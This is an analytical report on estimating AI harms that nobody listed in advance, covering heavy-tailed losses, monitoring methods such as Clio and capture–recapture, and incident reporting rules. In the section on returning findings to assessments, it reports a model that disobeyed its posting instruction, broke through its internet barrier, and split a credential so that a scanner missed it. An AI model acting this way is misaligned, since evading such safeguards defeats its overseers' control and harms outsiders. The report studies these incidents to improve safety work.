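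Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been a poor match for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfair rejections. But if the models share an error about someone, applying to more firms will help that person little.

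It is harder to say how much of this similarity is surprising. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the actual outcome, which is the same for all three models, so even forecasters with nothing in common would make similar errors whenever an unlikely event occurred. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimates of excess similarity can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. That is a good reason to be careful about blaming shared training data. But the cause of the similarity matters less when adding up harm, because models that all fail on a hard case do as much damage as models that copied each other's mistake.

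Systems that behave independently can also share a cause of harm if they depend on the same service. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models several firms whose AI agents use one piece of software. Each incident has a small chance of disrupting the service for all the firms. If the average number of disruptions is m, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᵐ. Suppose the agents cause 100 incidents a year and 1% of these disrupt the service. Then m is 1, and the chance of at least one disruption that year is 63%. If the agents' activity doubles, that chance rises to 86%.

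Such dependence is common in AI. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments rely on three model providers: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A flaw in one provider's model could reach many products at once, as OpenAI's flattering update reached its users. Other dangers they list include attacks that work on nearly every model and a court ruling that makes many deployers liable on the same day. They note that these risks are partly reduced because most application developers keep a second provider's model as a backup, and developers usually fix flaws quickly. Insurers mainly handle the remaining risk by excluding it from their policies or setting low payout limits, which suggests that they don't trust their ability to estimate it.

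A shared cause of harm matters less when choosing between options if it affects them all equally. If both versions of a chatbot run on the same cloud service, an outage could make the developer's forecast of total harm badly wrong without making its choice between them wrong.

### When a few events hold most of the harm

Independent harms can also have an unpredictable total if some are enormous. A common model for this is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event is larger than x is (m/x)^α. The smallest possible size is m, and α is the tail exponent. Events larger than 10x are 10^α times as rare as events larger than x, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. This factor is about 32 when α is 1.5 and about 14 when α is 1.16.

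For exponents above 1, the share of harm held by the largest events follows in three steps:

1. The largest fraction q of events are those above a threshold of m × q^(−1/α).
2. Events above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold, while all events together average α/(α − 1) times m.
3. The top fraction's share of the total is therefore q × q^(−1/α), which equals q^(1 − 1/α).

With an exponent of 1.16, the largest 1% of events account for about 53% of the harm. With an exponent of 1.5, they account for about 22%. The harms used earlier, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, could follow an exponential distribution, in which case the largest 1% would account for about 6%.

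This can make coverage depend on a few events. Suppose 1,000 incidents match the 1.16 case exactly. The ten largest would account for 53% of the total harm, so a list that included the kinds of harm in the other 990 but not in those ten would have coverage of only 47%.

Heavy tails also undermine the correlation formula. For any exponent of 2 or less, the theoretical variance is infinite, so σF or σU has no finite value. Real harm is limited by the number of people and the amount of wealth in the world, but a researcher with a few hundred incidents would still see the estimated correlation jump whenever a new largest event was added. More data improves the estimates slowly. Halving the relative error in a total takes four times as many events with ordinary variation, about eight times as many with an exponent of 1.5, and about 150 times as many with an exponent of 1.16.

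How well F predicts total harm also depends on whether foreseen or unforeseen harm has the heavy tail. If the largest events are all of kinds that the assessor named, F will make up most of the total and predict it well. If they are all unforeseen, F will be a poor predictor of the total, even if the assessor forecast F accurately.

### Measured tails

Cyber incidents are among the closest comparisons for AI, and researchers have found that their losses have very heavy tails. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of people's identity records lost in each data breach. When the exponent is below 1, even the theoretical average is infinite, so the formula for the top 1% doesn't apply. In their model, total losses grow more than proportionally with time, because a longer period is likely to include a larger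 breach than any before it. Doubling the period would multiply total losses by about 2.7. An assessor who projected the average of the early years forward would usually underestimate later losses.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found a similar exponent in newer data. They used a language model to find over 150 events that hit more than one organisation in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. Their estimate corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.74, which makes an event ten times as large about 5.5 times as rare. They measured size by the number of insured victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year, because the claims didn't record full economic losses.

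The data could not rule out two other curves, a lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off, both of which make the largest events rarer. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes earlier studies of data breaches that also fitted lognormal curves or put an upper limit on the Pareto distribution. The choice of curve has little effect on forecasts of ordinary events but a huge effect on forecasts of catastrophe. Using the pure power law, Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would occur about every 206 years. The standard deviation of that estimate across resampled data was 621 years. They also point out that the largest events may be self-limiting. For example, as news of the NotPetya attack spread, companies that it had not reached switched off their computers.

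Thefts from decentralised finance (financial services that run as programs on blockchains) are easier to measure in money. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) reports a power-law exponent of about 1.33 and finds that fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of the losses. If 1.33 is a tail exponent, the largest 1% of thefts would account for about 32% of losses. But some researchers report a different exponent, which is larger by one, and it isn't clear which one this is. The paper also treats a p-value below 0.001 as confirming the power law, but in the usual test of fit a value that low would count against it. The 80% figure is therefore much better evidence than the exponent.

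Nobody seems to have published a tail exponent for harm per AI incident, though insurers may have private estimates. The nearest published figure is from *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026), which grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fitted an exponent of about 2.53 to the number of reports per incident. Report counts measure attention, and a faulty benefits system may do more harm than a celebrity deepfake but get less coverage. The method may also have undercounted reports for the largest incidents. It retrieved 150 possible matches for each report in each of two searches, and the largest incident in the results has 151 reports.

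A better estimate would need the size of each harm in a common unit, which incident databases lack. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) used the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. The tracker's severity ratings rank harms, but don't show whether a severe harm is twice or a thousand times as bad as a minor one. They could still compare how concentrated the ratings were, and found the highest concentration for harm to the environment, infrastructure, property, people's bodies and democracy. This comparison may help set priorities for investigation, but it can't give a tail exponent.

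Some of the ratings are also wrong. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that 96% of incidents involving autonomous vehicles were rated negligible or minor in the severity field. Known fatal crashes, including those involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018, were not rated "severe". A tail fitted to such data would miss the events that matter most.

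*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests estimating AI losses by starting with known losses from a similar technology and adding a small, expert-chosen probability of an extreme failure. The estimate then depends mostly on the probability the experts choose. If an ordinary failure costs 1 unit and an extreme one averages 10,000, a 0.1% chance that a failure is extreme gives an average cost of about 11 units, while a 1% chance gives about 101. The approach in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) is more cautious. It uses past losses in neighbouring fields to check that its scenarios cover a realistic range, from small customer disputes to billion-dollar payment failures, but does not estimate how often AI agents will cause such losses.

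So whether AI harm has a heavy tail today is an open question. Trout and colleagues think it could develop one, because the worst incidents have become more severe, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths. A few examples can't establish the shape of a distribution, but more capable systems with access to money and infrastructure could cause larger losses than a chatbot that misquotes a policy.

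When harm has a heavy tail, decision reliability can be close to 100% for a policy that is much too dangerous. Suppose option A has 10 units less foreseen harm than option B. Each also carries a small risk of an unforeseen catastrophe that causes a million units of harm, 2 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 1,000 for B. Choosing A turns out best about 99.8% of the time, because usually neither catastrophe happens, but A causes 990 more units of harm on average. A long record of good outcomes would make A look like the right choice until a catastrophe happened.

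### How safeguards change what remains

Developers mostly build safeguards against harms they have listed, and preventing those harms lowers coverage, as the chatbot example showed. Low coverage therefore doesn't by itself show that an assessment was poor. Suppose a system could cause 100 units of harm, of which 80 are listed in the assessment, and safeguards prevent 90% of the listed harm and none of the rest. Then 8 units of listed harm and 20 of unlisted harm remain, so coverage is 8/28, or 29%, even though the assessment included most of the potential harm and helped prevent 72 units of it.

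In the same illustration, the effect grows with the strength of the safeguards:

| Share of named harm stopped | Foreseen harm left | Unforeseen harm left | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 8 | 20 | 28 | 29% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4% |

A poor assessment could produce the same 29% coverage. If a developer named only 29 of the 100 units of harm and prevented none of them, the system would cause more than three times as much harm. To distinguish the two developers, an auditor would need an estimate of the harm that safeguards prevented. Counting blocked requests would give only a rough estimate, because some people whose requests are blocked will find another tool, and others would never have acted on the answer.

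Safeguards can also weaken the correlation, and foreseen harm is a much better guide to total harm when only some developers are careful than when all of them are. Suppose F and U are independent, with standard deviations across systems of 40 and 10. The correlation between F and T is then 0.97. If every developer prevents 90% of foreseen harm, the standard deviation of F drops to 4 and the correlation to 0.37. Now suppose that only half of the developers do this, and that every system has 80 units of potential foreseen harm. F is then 8 for the careful half and 80 for the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of 36 and a correlation with T of 0.96.

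Safeguards can also change which of two versions causes less total harm. If one version has 40 units less potential foreseen harm than the other but 10 units more unforeseen harm, it causes less total harm without safeguards. Once safeguards stop 90% of the foreseen harm in both versions, its 40-unit advantage shrinks to 4 units, and it causes 6 units more total harm than the other.

Using several versions of a program as a safeguard can still leave failures that the versions share. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write programs to the same specification, for a system that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial check on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of the programs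 made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. They used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

The researchers then took a majority vote within every group of three programs. This cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 inputs on average, and none was wrong on more than 419. Voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one program, so almost all those that remained were shared. The study covered only one specification, and Ron and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other kinds of software. Still, a developer who measured failures only before adding the vote would have had a poor idea of which failures would remain.

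### Which conditions hold

Several of these conditions may apply to a system at once, and no single coverage figure can show which ones do. Each condition affects the three measures differently and requires different data to test for.

| Condition | Coverage | Predictive accuracy | Decision reliability | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and U both grow with use | No change if both grow at the same rate | Higher across systems | Little help when the options have similar use | Harm of each kind, with the amount of use, for many systems |
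| The same deployers are careless about listed and unlisted harms | Depends on the mix of harm | Higher | Higher if the options differ in care | Harm per use, compared across deployers |
| Reducing a listed harm increases an unlisted one | Lower | Lower, or even reversed | Lower | Trends in both kinds of harm before and after the change |
| Unforeseen harms are many, small and independent | Low if they add up to a lot | High if earlier systems show the average | High when the foreseen difference is large and the unforeseen averages are equal | Total harm from several similar systems |
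| Many harms share a cause | Varies from year to year | Lower | Little change if the cause affects all options equally | Records of which systems fail together and which services they share |
| Unforeseen harm has a heavy tail | Depends on a few events | Low and unstable | Can look high even when the choice is bad on average | Sizes of many incidents in a common unit |
| Safeguards stop most listed harm | Lower | Lower if all developers use them, higher if only some do | Depends more on unforeseen differences | Estimates of harm with and without the safeguards |

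## Monitoring methods that can find harms nobody listed

Estimating how much unforeseen harm an AI system causes requires finding some of it first. This takes post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and analysing information about a system's behaviour and effects once it is in use. Medicine has decades of experience with this because drug regulators assume that trials before approval will miss some harms.

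### What turns up after approval

Drug trials miss harms partly because they are small. If 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none has liver failure, the trial can rule out only rates above about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Trials also tend to end before slow harms appear.

To measure how often new risks emerge after approval, Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, in a 2017 study whose abstract katheride reprints in *Hot Topics*, a medical library's blog. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent warnings on a drug's label) and FDA safety announcements. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs (32%) had at least one such event. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The median time to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, and three-quarters of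 the affected drugs took at least 2.5 years, so a review after one year would have found little.

Events were about twice as frequent for drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline. Hurried reviewers missing things could be part of the reason, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, so speed alone can't explain the difference.

The 32% is a share of drugs, not of harm, so it doesn't directly measure coverage. It also depends on what counts as an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on early evidence from 2011 to 2020, and reports later safety actions for 36 of them (69%). But 33 of the 36 had a new entry under "warnings and precautions", which Downing and colleagues didn't count as an event. By their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%)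 would have had one.

Medical devices that use AI are a closer comparison. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 such devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that the FDA clears by the same route. That route doesn't require manufacturers to test a device on patients first. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for wrong diagnoses or measurements, which is the most obvious way for a diagnostic device to fail. Better testing would probably have prevented more of these recalls than a longer list of harms would have.

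*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found 43 recalls among 903 devices, half of them within about 15 months of approval. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no report in either the FDA's database of adverse events or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Public incident reports therefore often missed problems serious enough for a recall, although Ren and colleagues matched records by device and manufacturer name and may have overlooked some reports.

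Most drug reactions also go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with a more thorough search for reactions. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported. For serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

These rates vary too much to correct the reports with a single multiplier. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which doctors and others had reported only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. But at one Australian centre, 72% of patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Chatbot users probably report harm even less often than doctors do, since most have no training in spotting it and no obvious place to report it.

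### Open reports, screened for unusual combinations

An open reporting system lets users, clinicians and bystanders describe what went wrong in their own words. Analysts then screen the reports in four steps:

1. They remove duplicates and sort the reports by product and type of harm, adding a new type whenever none fits.
2. For each combination of product and harm, they calculate how many reports they would expect if the two were unrelated.
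3. They flag the combinations with far more reports than expected.
4. Specialists read the flagged reports and look for other evidence that the product caused the harm.

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about chatbots, including 1,000 about one particular chatbot. Across all chatbots, 200 reports describe users who stopped taking prescribed medicine. If this harm were unrelated to which chatbot was used, about 1,000 × 200 / 10,000 = 20 of that chatbot's reports would describe it. If 60 did, the chatbot would be worth investigating, even if its developer had never thought of this harm.

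The method fails if the reporting form has no category for a new type of harm. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices in the FDA's database. The FDA's form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, with no good category for problems typical of AI, such as a model that works well overall but badly for one group of patients, or one that becomes less accurate as the patients change. No report gave the event's location, information that would help an analyst notice either problem. The two events classified as deaths came with statements that the device was not involved.

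Reports also cluster in a few products. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their table the four largest product types account for 82%. They caution that a product with many reports isn't necessarily worse, because its manufacturer may be more diligent about reporting.

Screening compares reports with other reports, so it can't show how often a harm occurs. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, which used the FDA's drug reports, lists other problems, including duplicate reports and the extra reports that follow publicity about a side effect. Its main analysis flagged 31 types of reaction, but only 21 still met the test when the researchers excluded reports with incomplete information.

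An analyst who knows the number of users and the usual rate of an injury can do better. Suppose a million people use a system, and a rare injury normally affects 10 people in a million each year. Hospitals record 20 cases among the users. If the cases are independent and the system has no effect, the number of cases follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance of at least 20 is

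P(X ≥ 20) = 1 − Σ e⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / k! ≈ 0.003

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 19. An excess this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, which is good reason to investigate. It isn't proof, because an analyst who screened 1,000 harmless combinations in this way would expect about three such results.

The calculation also assumes that hospitals record every case. If the analyst had only voluntary reports covering 6% of cases, the 20 injuries would produce one or two reports and nobody would notice. With a billion users, the same doubling would raise the number of reports from about 600 to 1,200. That increase would be easy to see, but a news story that made people twice as likely to report would produce the same increase.

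The same problem affects AI incident databases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. They propose estimating trends in total harm and in exposure separately, much as Trout and colleagues compared incidents with use.

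An example from Mengesha and colleagues shows how hard even the first estimate can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases where a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But three of the 12 described safety tests, and another three described groups of users, including one based on figures from OpenAI. When they estimated how many harmful conversations the entries represented, they got two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. They advise analysts to give no estimate when the highest plausible value is more than 100 times the lowest.

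A reporting system's design affects which harms it can reveal. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend compulsory reports only for narrowly defined severe events and voluntary reports for the rest, because a broad duty could overwhelm the system with poor reports. That seems sensible, but nobody can narrowly define a harm they haven't thought of, so reports of unlisted harms would come mainly through the voluntary channel, where people have the least reason to report.

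### Grouping conversations to find patterns

A developer doesn't have to wait for reports, because it already holds records of how people use its product. Reading millions of private conversations would be impractical and intrusive, so Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to summarise them:

1. A language model describes each conversation by features such as its topic or the task the user wants done, and leaves out personal details.
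2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary.
4. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the remaining groups into a hierarchy, which staff can browse from broad subjects down to narrow ones.

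Clio forms its groups from the conversations, so nobody has to name a harm in advance. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing, but the test didn't measure how well it finds harm.

Clio can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Anthropic's model Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request looked harmless, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also showed that Anthropic's automatic filters often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

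Anthropic also used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. The company says the computer-use search helped it refine its safety measures, but it doesn't name a new kind of harm that either search found. The three cases of abuse it describes in most detail were already against its rules. This is good evidence that clustering can find unnoticed cases of known kinds of misuse, but much weaker evidence that it can find harms nobody had listed.

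Clio is particularly weak at finding rare harms, partly because its privacy protections hide groups of conversations below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers could extract private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, a harm would have to occur in about one in 20,000 to form its own group. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 50,000 cases. Anthropic drops the minimum when it investigates abuse, and can then trace results to individual accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is still not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

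Stronger privacy protections could make unlisted harms harder to find. Clio's protections have no mathematical guarantee, so *Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system that uses differential privacy. This formally limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. The limit protects users, but it also means a harm affecting only one or two of them can barely change what the analyst sees.

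The larger gap is that conversations don't record what happens afterwards, a limit Clio shares with OpenAI's simulations. Clio might show a growing group of affectionate late-night conversations, but not whether those users had stopped seeing their friends, unless they mentioned it. It also wouldn't show harm to someone who never used the chatbot, such as the victim of a scam that a user wrote with its help. Anthropic's published results also leave out business customers.

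### Comparing exposed and unexposed groups

Harm that nobody connects with AI may still show up in medical, school or employment records. Researchers can look for it by comparing people who have been exposed to a system with similar people who have not:

1. They choose outcomes that somebody records for both groups in the same way, whether or not anyone suspects AI.
2. They identify an exposed group and a comparable unexposed group.
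3. They measure the outcomes in both groups over the same period.
4. They adjust for other differences between the groups, or avoid most of them by deciding at random who gets the system first.
5. They test whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would explain.

Researchers have to choose an outcome to measure, but they don't have to know how the system might affect it. A study of sleep problems could detect harm from late-night chats, stressful advice or something nobody has considered.

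Common conditions need very large samples. Suppose 5.00% of people have a sleep disorder, and a chatbot raises this to 5.05% among its users. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.0500 and p₂ = 0.0505, n is about 3 million. If the increase were half as large, each group would need about 12 million people.

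By comparison, nearly 1,000 people took part in the trial of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. A trial of that size with two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase only if the chatbot raised the rate from 5% to about 9.6% or more.

An increase of 0.05 percentage points barely changes any one user's risk, but among a billion users it means 500,000 extra cases. The doubling of the rare injury would add far fewer cases, although it is much easier to notice.

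| | Rare injury | Sleep disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 10 in a million | 5.00% |
| Rate among users | 20 in a million | 5.05% |
| Relative increase | 100% | 1% |
| Extra cases in a billion users | 10,000 | 500,000 |

Incident reports would not reveal the increase in sleep disorders. About 50 million of the billion users would have had a sleep disorder anyway, and the chatbot would cause only about one case in 100. Neither the patients nor their doctors could tell which cases it caused, and no journalist would write about any of them.

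A large sample doesn't correct for differences between users and non-users. Suppose 10% of people over 60 have a sleep disorder, compared with 4% of everyone else. If 17.5% of users and 16.7% of non-users were over 60, age alone would explain the whole difference between a rate of 5.05% among users and 5.00% among non-users. Researchers can adjust for age, but probably not for every difference this small. For example, lonely people may use a chatbot more and may also sleep worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

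Random assignment largely avoids this. A company with hundreds of millions of users could give a new memory feature to 3 million randomly chosen people some months before another 3 million. It would still need to learn how both groups slept, by asking them or by linking their accounts to medical records with their permission. Many people would refuse or drop out, and they might differ from those who took part throughout. Once everyone has the feature, the comparison group is gone, so the company has to plan the study before release.

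Even a perfect comparison of users with non-users can miss harm that spreads to both. Li and colleagues found that most generative AI incidents harmed people who hadn't used the system. If deepfake scams raised everyone's anxiety equally, the comparison would show no difference. To detect such harm, researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries, or the same place before and after a release. With so few comparisons, they could detect only large effects.

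### Estimating what nobody has reported

Reports also contain some information about what is still missing. A method named after the mathematicians I.J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new type of harm. Suppose analysts have sorted 600 reports into types, and 48 of those types have appeared only once. The estimate is

48 / 600 = 8%

Of the 600 reports, 48 describe a type of harm that appears in no other report, so each of those types would have been new if its report had arrived last. If future reports come from the same mix as past ones, about 8% of the next few should also describe a new type.

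This is close to a measure of coverage. An organisation that used every type of harm reported so far as its list could expect the list to cover about 92% of the next reports. Like coverage, this figure depends on how finely the analysts divide harms. If they merged all scams into one type, many of the types that had appeared only once would disappear, and the estimated share of next reports that belong to a new type would fall. Duplicates also lower that estimate. If every event were recorded twice and nobody noticed, no type would have appeared only once, and the estimate would be zero however many harms remained undiscovered.

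Capture–recapture estimates the total number of incidents, including unreported ones. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Suppose one incident list has 400 entries, another has 300, and 60 incidents are on both. The first list then includes 60 of the 300 incidents on the second, or 20%. If it also includes 20% of all incidents, the total is

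400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two lists contain 640 different incidents between them, so about 1,360 would be on neither.

*Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency* (Rey, Gras and colleagues, 2022) used this method to estimate the number of kidney injuries caused by drugs at a French hospital over six months. A search of hospital records found 445 cases. The national reporting system held 36, 27 of them among the 445. The estimated total is 445 × 36 / 27, or 593, with a 95% confidence interval of 485 to 702. Only 6% of the estimated cases had reached the reporting system, although health professionals in France must report such reactions.

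The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Rey and colleagues list this among their conditions, but their data give some reason to doubt that it held. About 53% of the reported cases were of the most severe grade, compared with 18% of those found only in hospital records. If severe cases were also easier to find in the records, the overlap between the lists would be too large and the estimate of 593 too low.

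This problem is worse in AI incident databases. Mengesha and colleagues note that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw their entries from news reports. Both are therefore likely to include incidents that made headlines and miss those that no journalist covered. If the true total is 2,000 but shared news sources raise the overlap from 60 to 120, the estimate falls to 1,000. At best, the calculation estimates how many incidents journalists covered, not how many occurred. A more independent second source, such as hospital records or a survey, would help much more than another news database.

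Mistakes in matching can instead make the estimate too high. If the analysts failed to recognise half of the 60 shared incidents because the two databases described them differently, they would estimate a total of 4,000.

Neither method puts an upper limit on how severe the unseen harms could be. In the Good–Turing example, about 92 of the next 100 reports would be of familiar types and eight would be of new types. If one of those eight did 10,000 times as much harm as each of the other 99 reports, the familiar types would account for less than 1% of the harm. The 1,360 missing incidents could all be trivial, or one of them could be worse than everything on both lists.

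### Returning findings to the next assessment

Monitoring can improve the next harm assessment if someone turns its findings into tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this for a model that works on its own for long periods. The company gave some staff access under close monitoring, and the model behaved in ways existing tests had not caught.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The task's public instructions said to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in the barrier meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at such barriers. OpenAI soon closed the public submission, but outsiders had already seen it and built on it.

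In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never read it whole. Checking each action separately might have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI paused access and built tests from the failures it had observed, which it calls incident-derived evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

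OpenAI's account is useful but gives no figures. Its most important claim is that models which did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use, but readers can't tell how large the improvement was or how many failures remained. OpenAI also wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the same day, it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. That attack took place in a different setting, but it shows that a clean record in one monitored setting is weak evidence of safety in another.

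A developer could also train a model to pass every test built from past failures and still know little about unseen failures. The developer would learn more by keeping some incidents out of training, testing the model on those, and continuing to look for new incidents.

Other organisations can learn from an incident only if they recognise that it applies to them. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a way to find relevant cases in the AI Incident Database. Searching by the name of a model or company works badly, because one model may have dozens of unrelated uses, and the same use may go wrong with any model. Trustible, the AI governance company where Kornilova works, compares intended purposes instead. For each incident, a language model writes a statement of purpose that somebody could plausibly have written before release. It also writes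 a statement for each of a client's planned uses, and software looks for pairs with similar meanings. A company planning to buy a coding assistant would then see an incident in which a different assistant reproduced code without a licence.

Kornilova and colleagues don't report how often the matches were useful, or whether any client prevented a harm because of one. They do warn that the absence of a match is not evidence of safety. Tang and colleagues' RiskLens also recommends past incidents for new products, and its evidence has the same gap. Matching by purpose could also miss weaknesses that products with different purposes share. For example, a hidden instruction in a web page might take over either an AI travel agent or a coding assistant.

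An organisation that adds new harms to its list should keep a dated copy of the version it used at release, because it can't work out the original assessment's coverage from the updated list.

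## Reporting duties and limits on release

Suppose a hospital notices that its AI system for ranking urgent cases puts some patients with chest pain too low on the list. The hospital can stop using the system, but other hospitals will keep using it until someone who can correct or withdraw it is told. Monitoring therefore does little good unless those who hold the data must report problems and those who receive the reports can act on them.

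Stein and Dunlop (2024) write in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in healthcare works best alongside standard corrective actions. They add that accident investigations by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. One plausible reason is that richer countries can better afford to carry out the boards' recommendations.

### Who sees what

Usually no single party sees both how people use an AI system and what happens to them afterwards. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the available information by who holds it. The table adapts that scheme and gives hospitals and banks a separate row.

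| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test results and conversations on its own products | Users' lives after the conversation |
| Platform that hosts the model | Amount of use by customer, sector and region | Harm caused by customers' products |
| Company that builds a product on the model | What people use the product for, and their complaints | The same fault in other companies' products |
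| Hospital or bank that uses the product | What happens to its own patients or customers | Whether other organisations have the same problem |
| User or affected person | Their own experience | Whether AI was involved, and whether others had the same experience |
| Regulator | What the others report | Most everyday use |

Stein and colleagues propose that governments link these pieces of information. In the hospital example, doctors might notice too many missed heart attacks, the platform's operator would know which hospitals use the same model, and the company that makes the product would know when it last changed the software. Together they could work out whether an update caused the problem.

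Governments could start by asking for simple figures, such as the number of users and the amount of use in each sector. There is a precedent in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and can compel businesses to answer surveys. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that figures by sector could reveal commercial opportunities to competitors.

Current arrangements for reporting AI harms are inadequate. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. The law now requires some companies to share information, but mostly after a serious incident.

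### Reporting under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release under a written plan. Article 73 requires the same providers to report any serious incident, which means one where the system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
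- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

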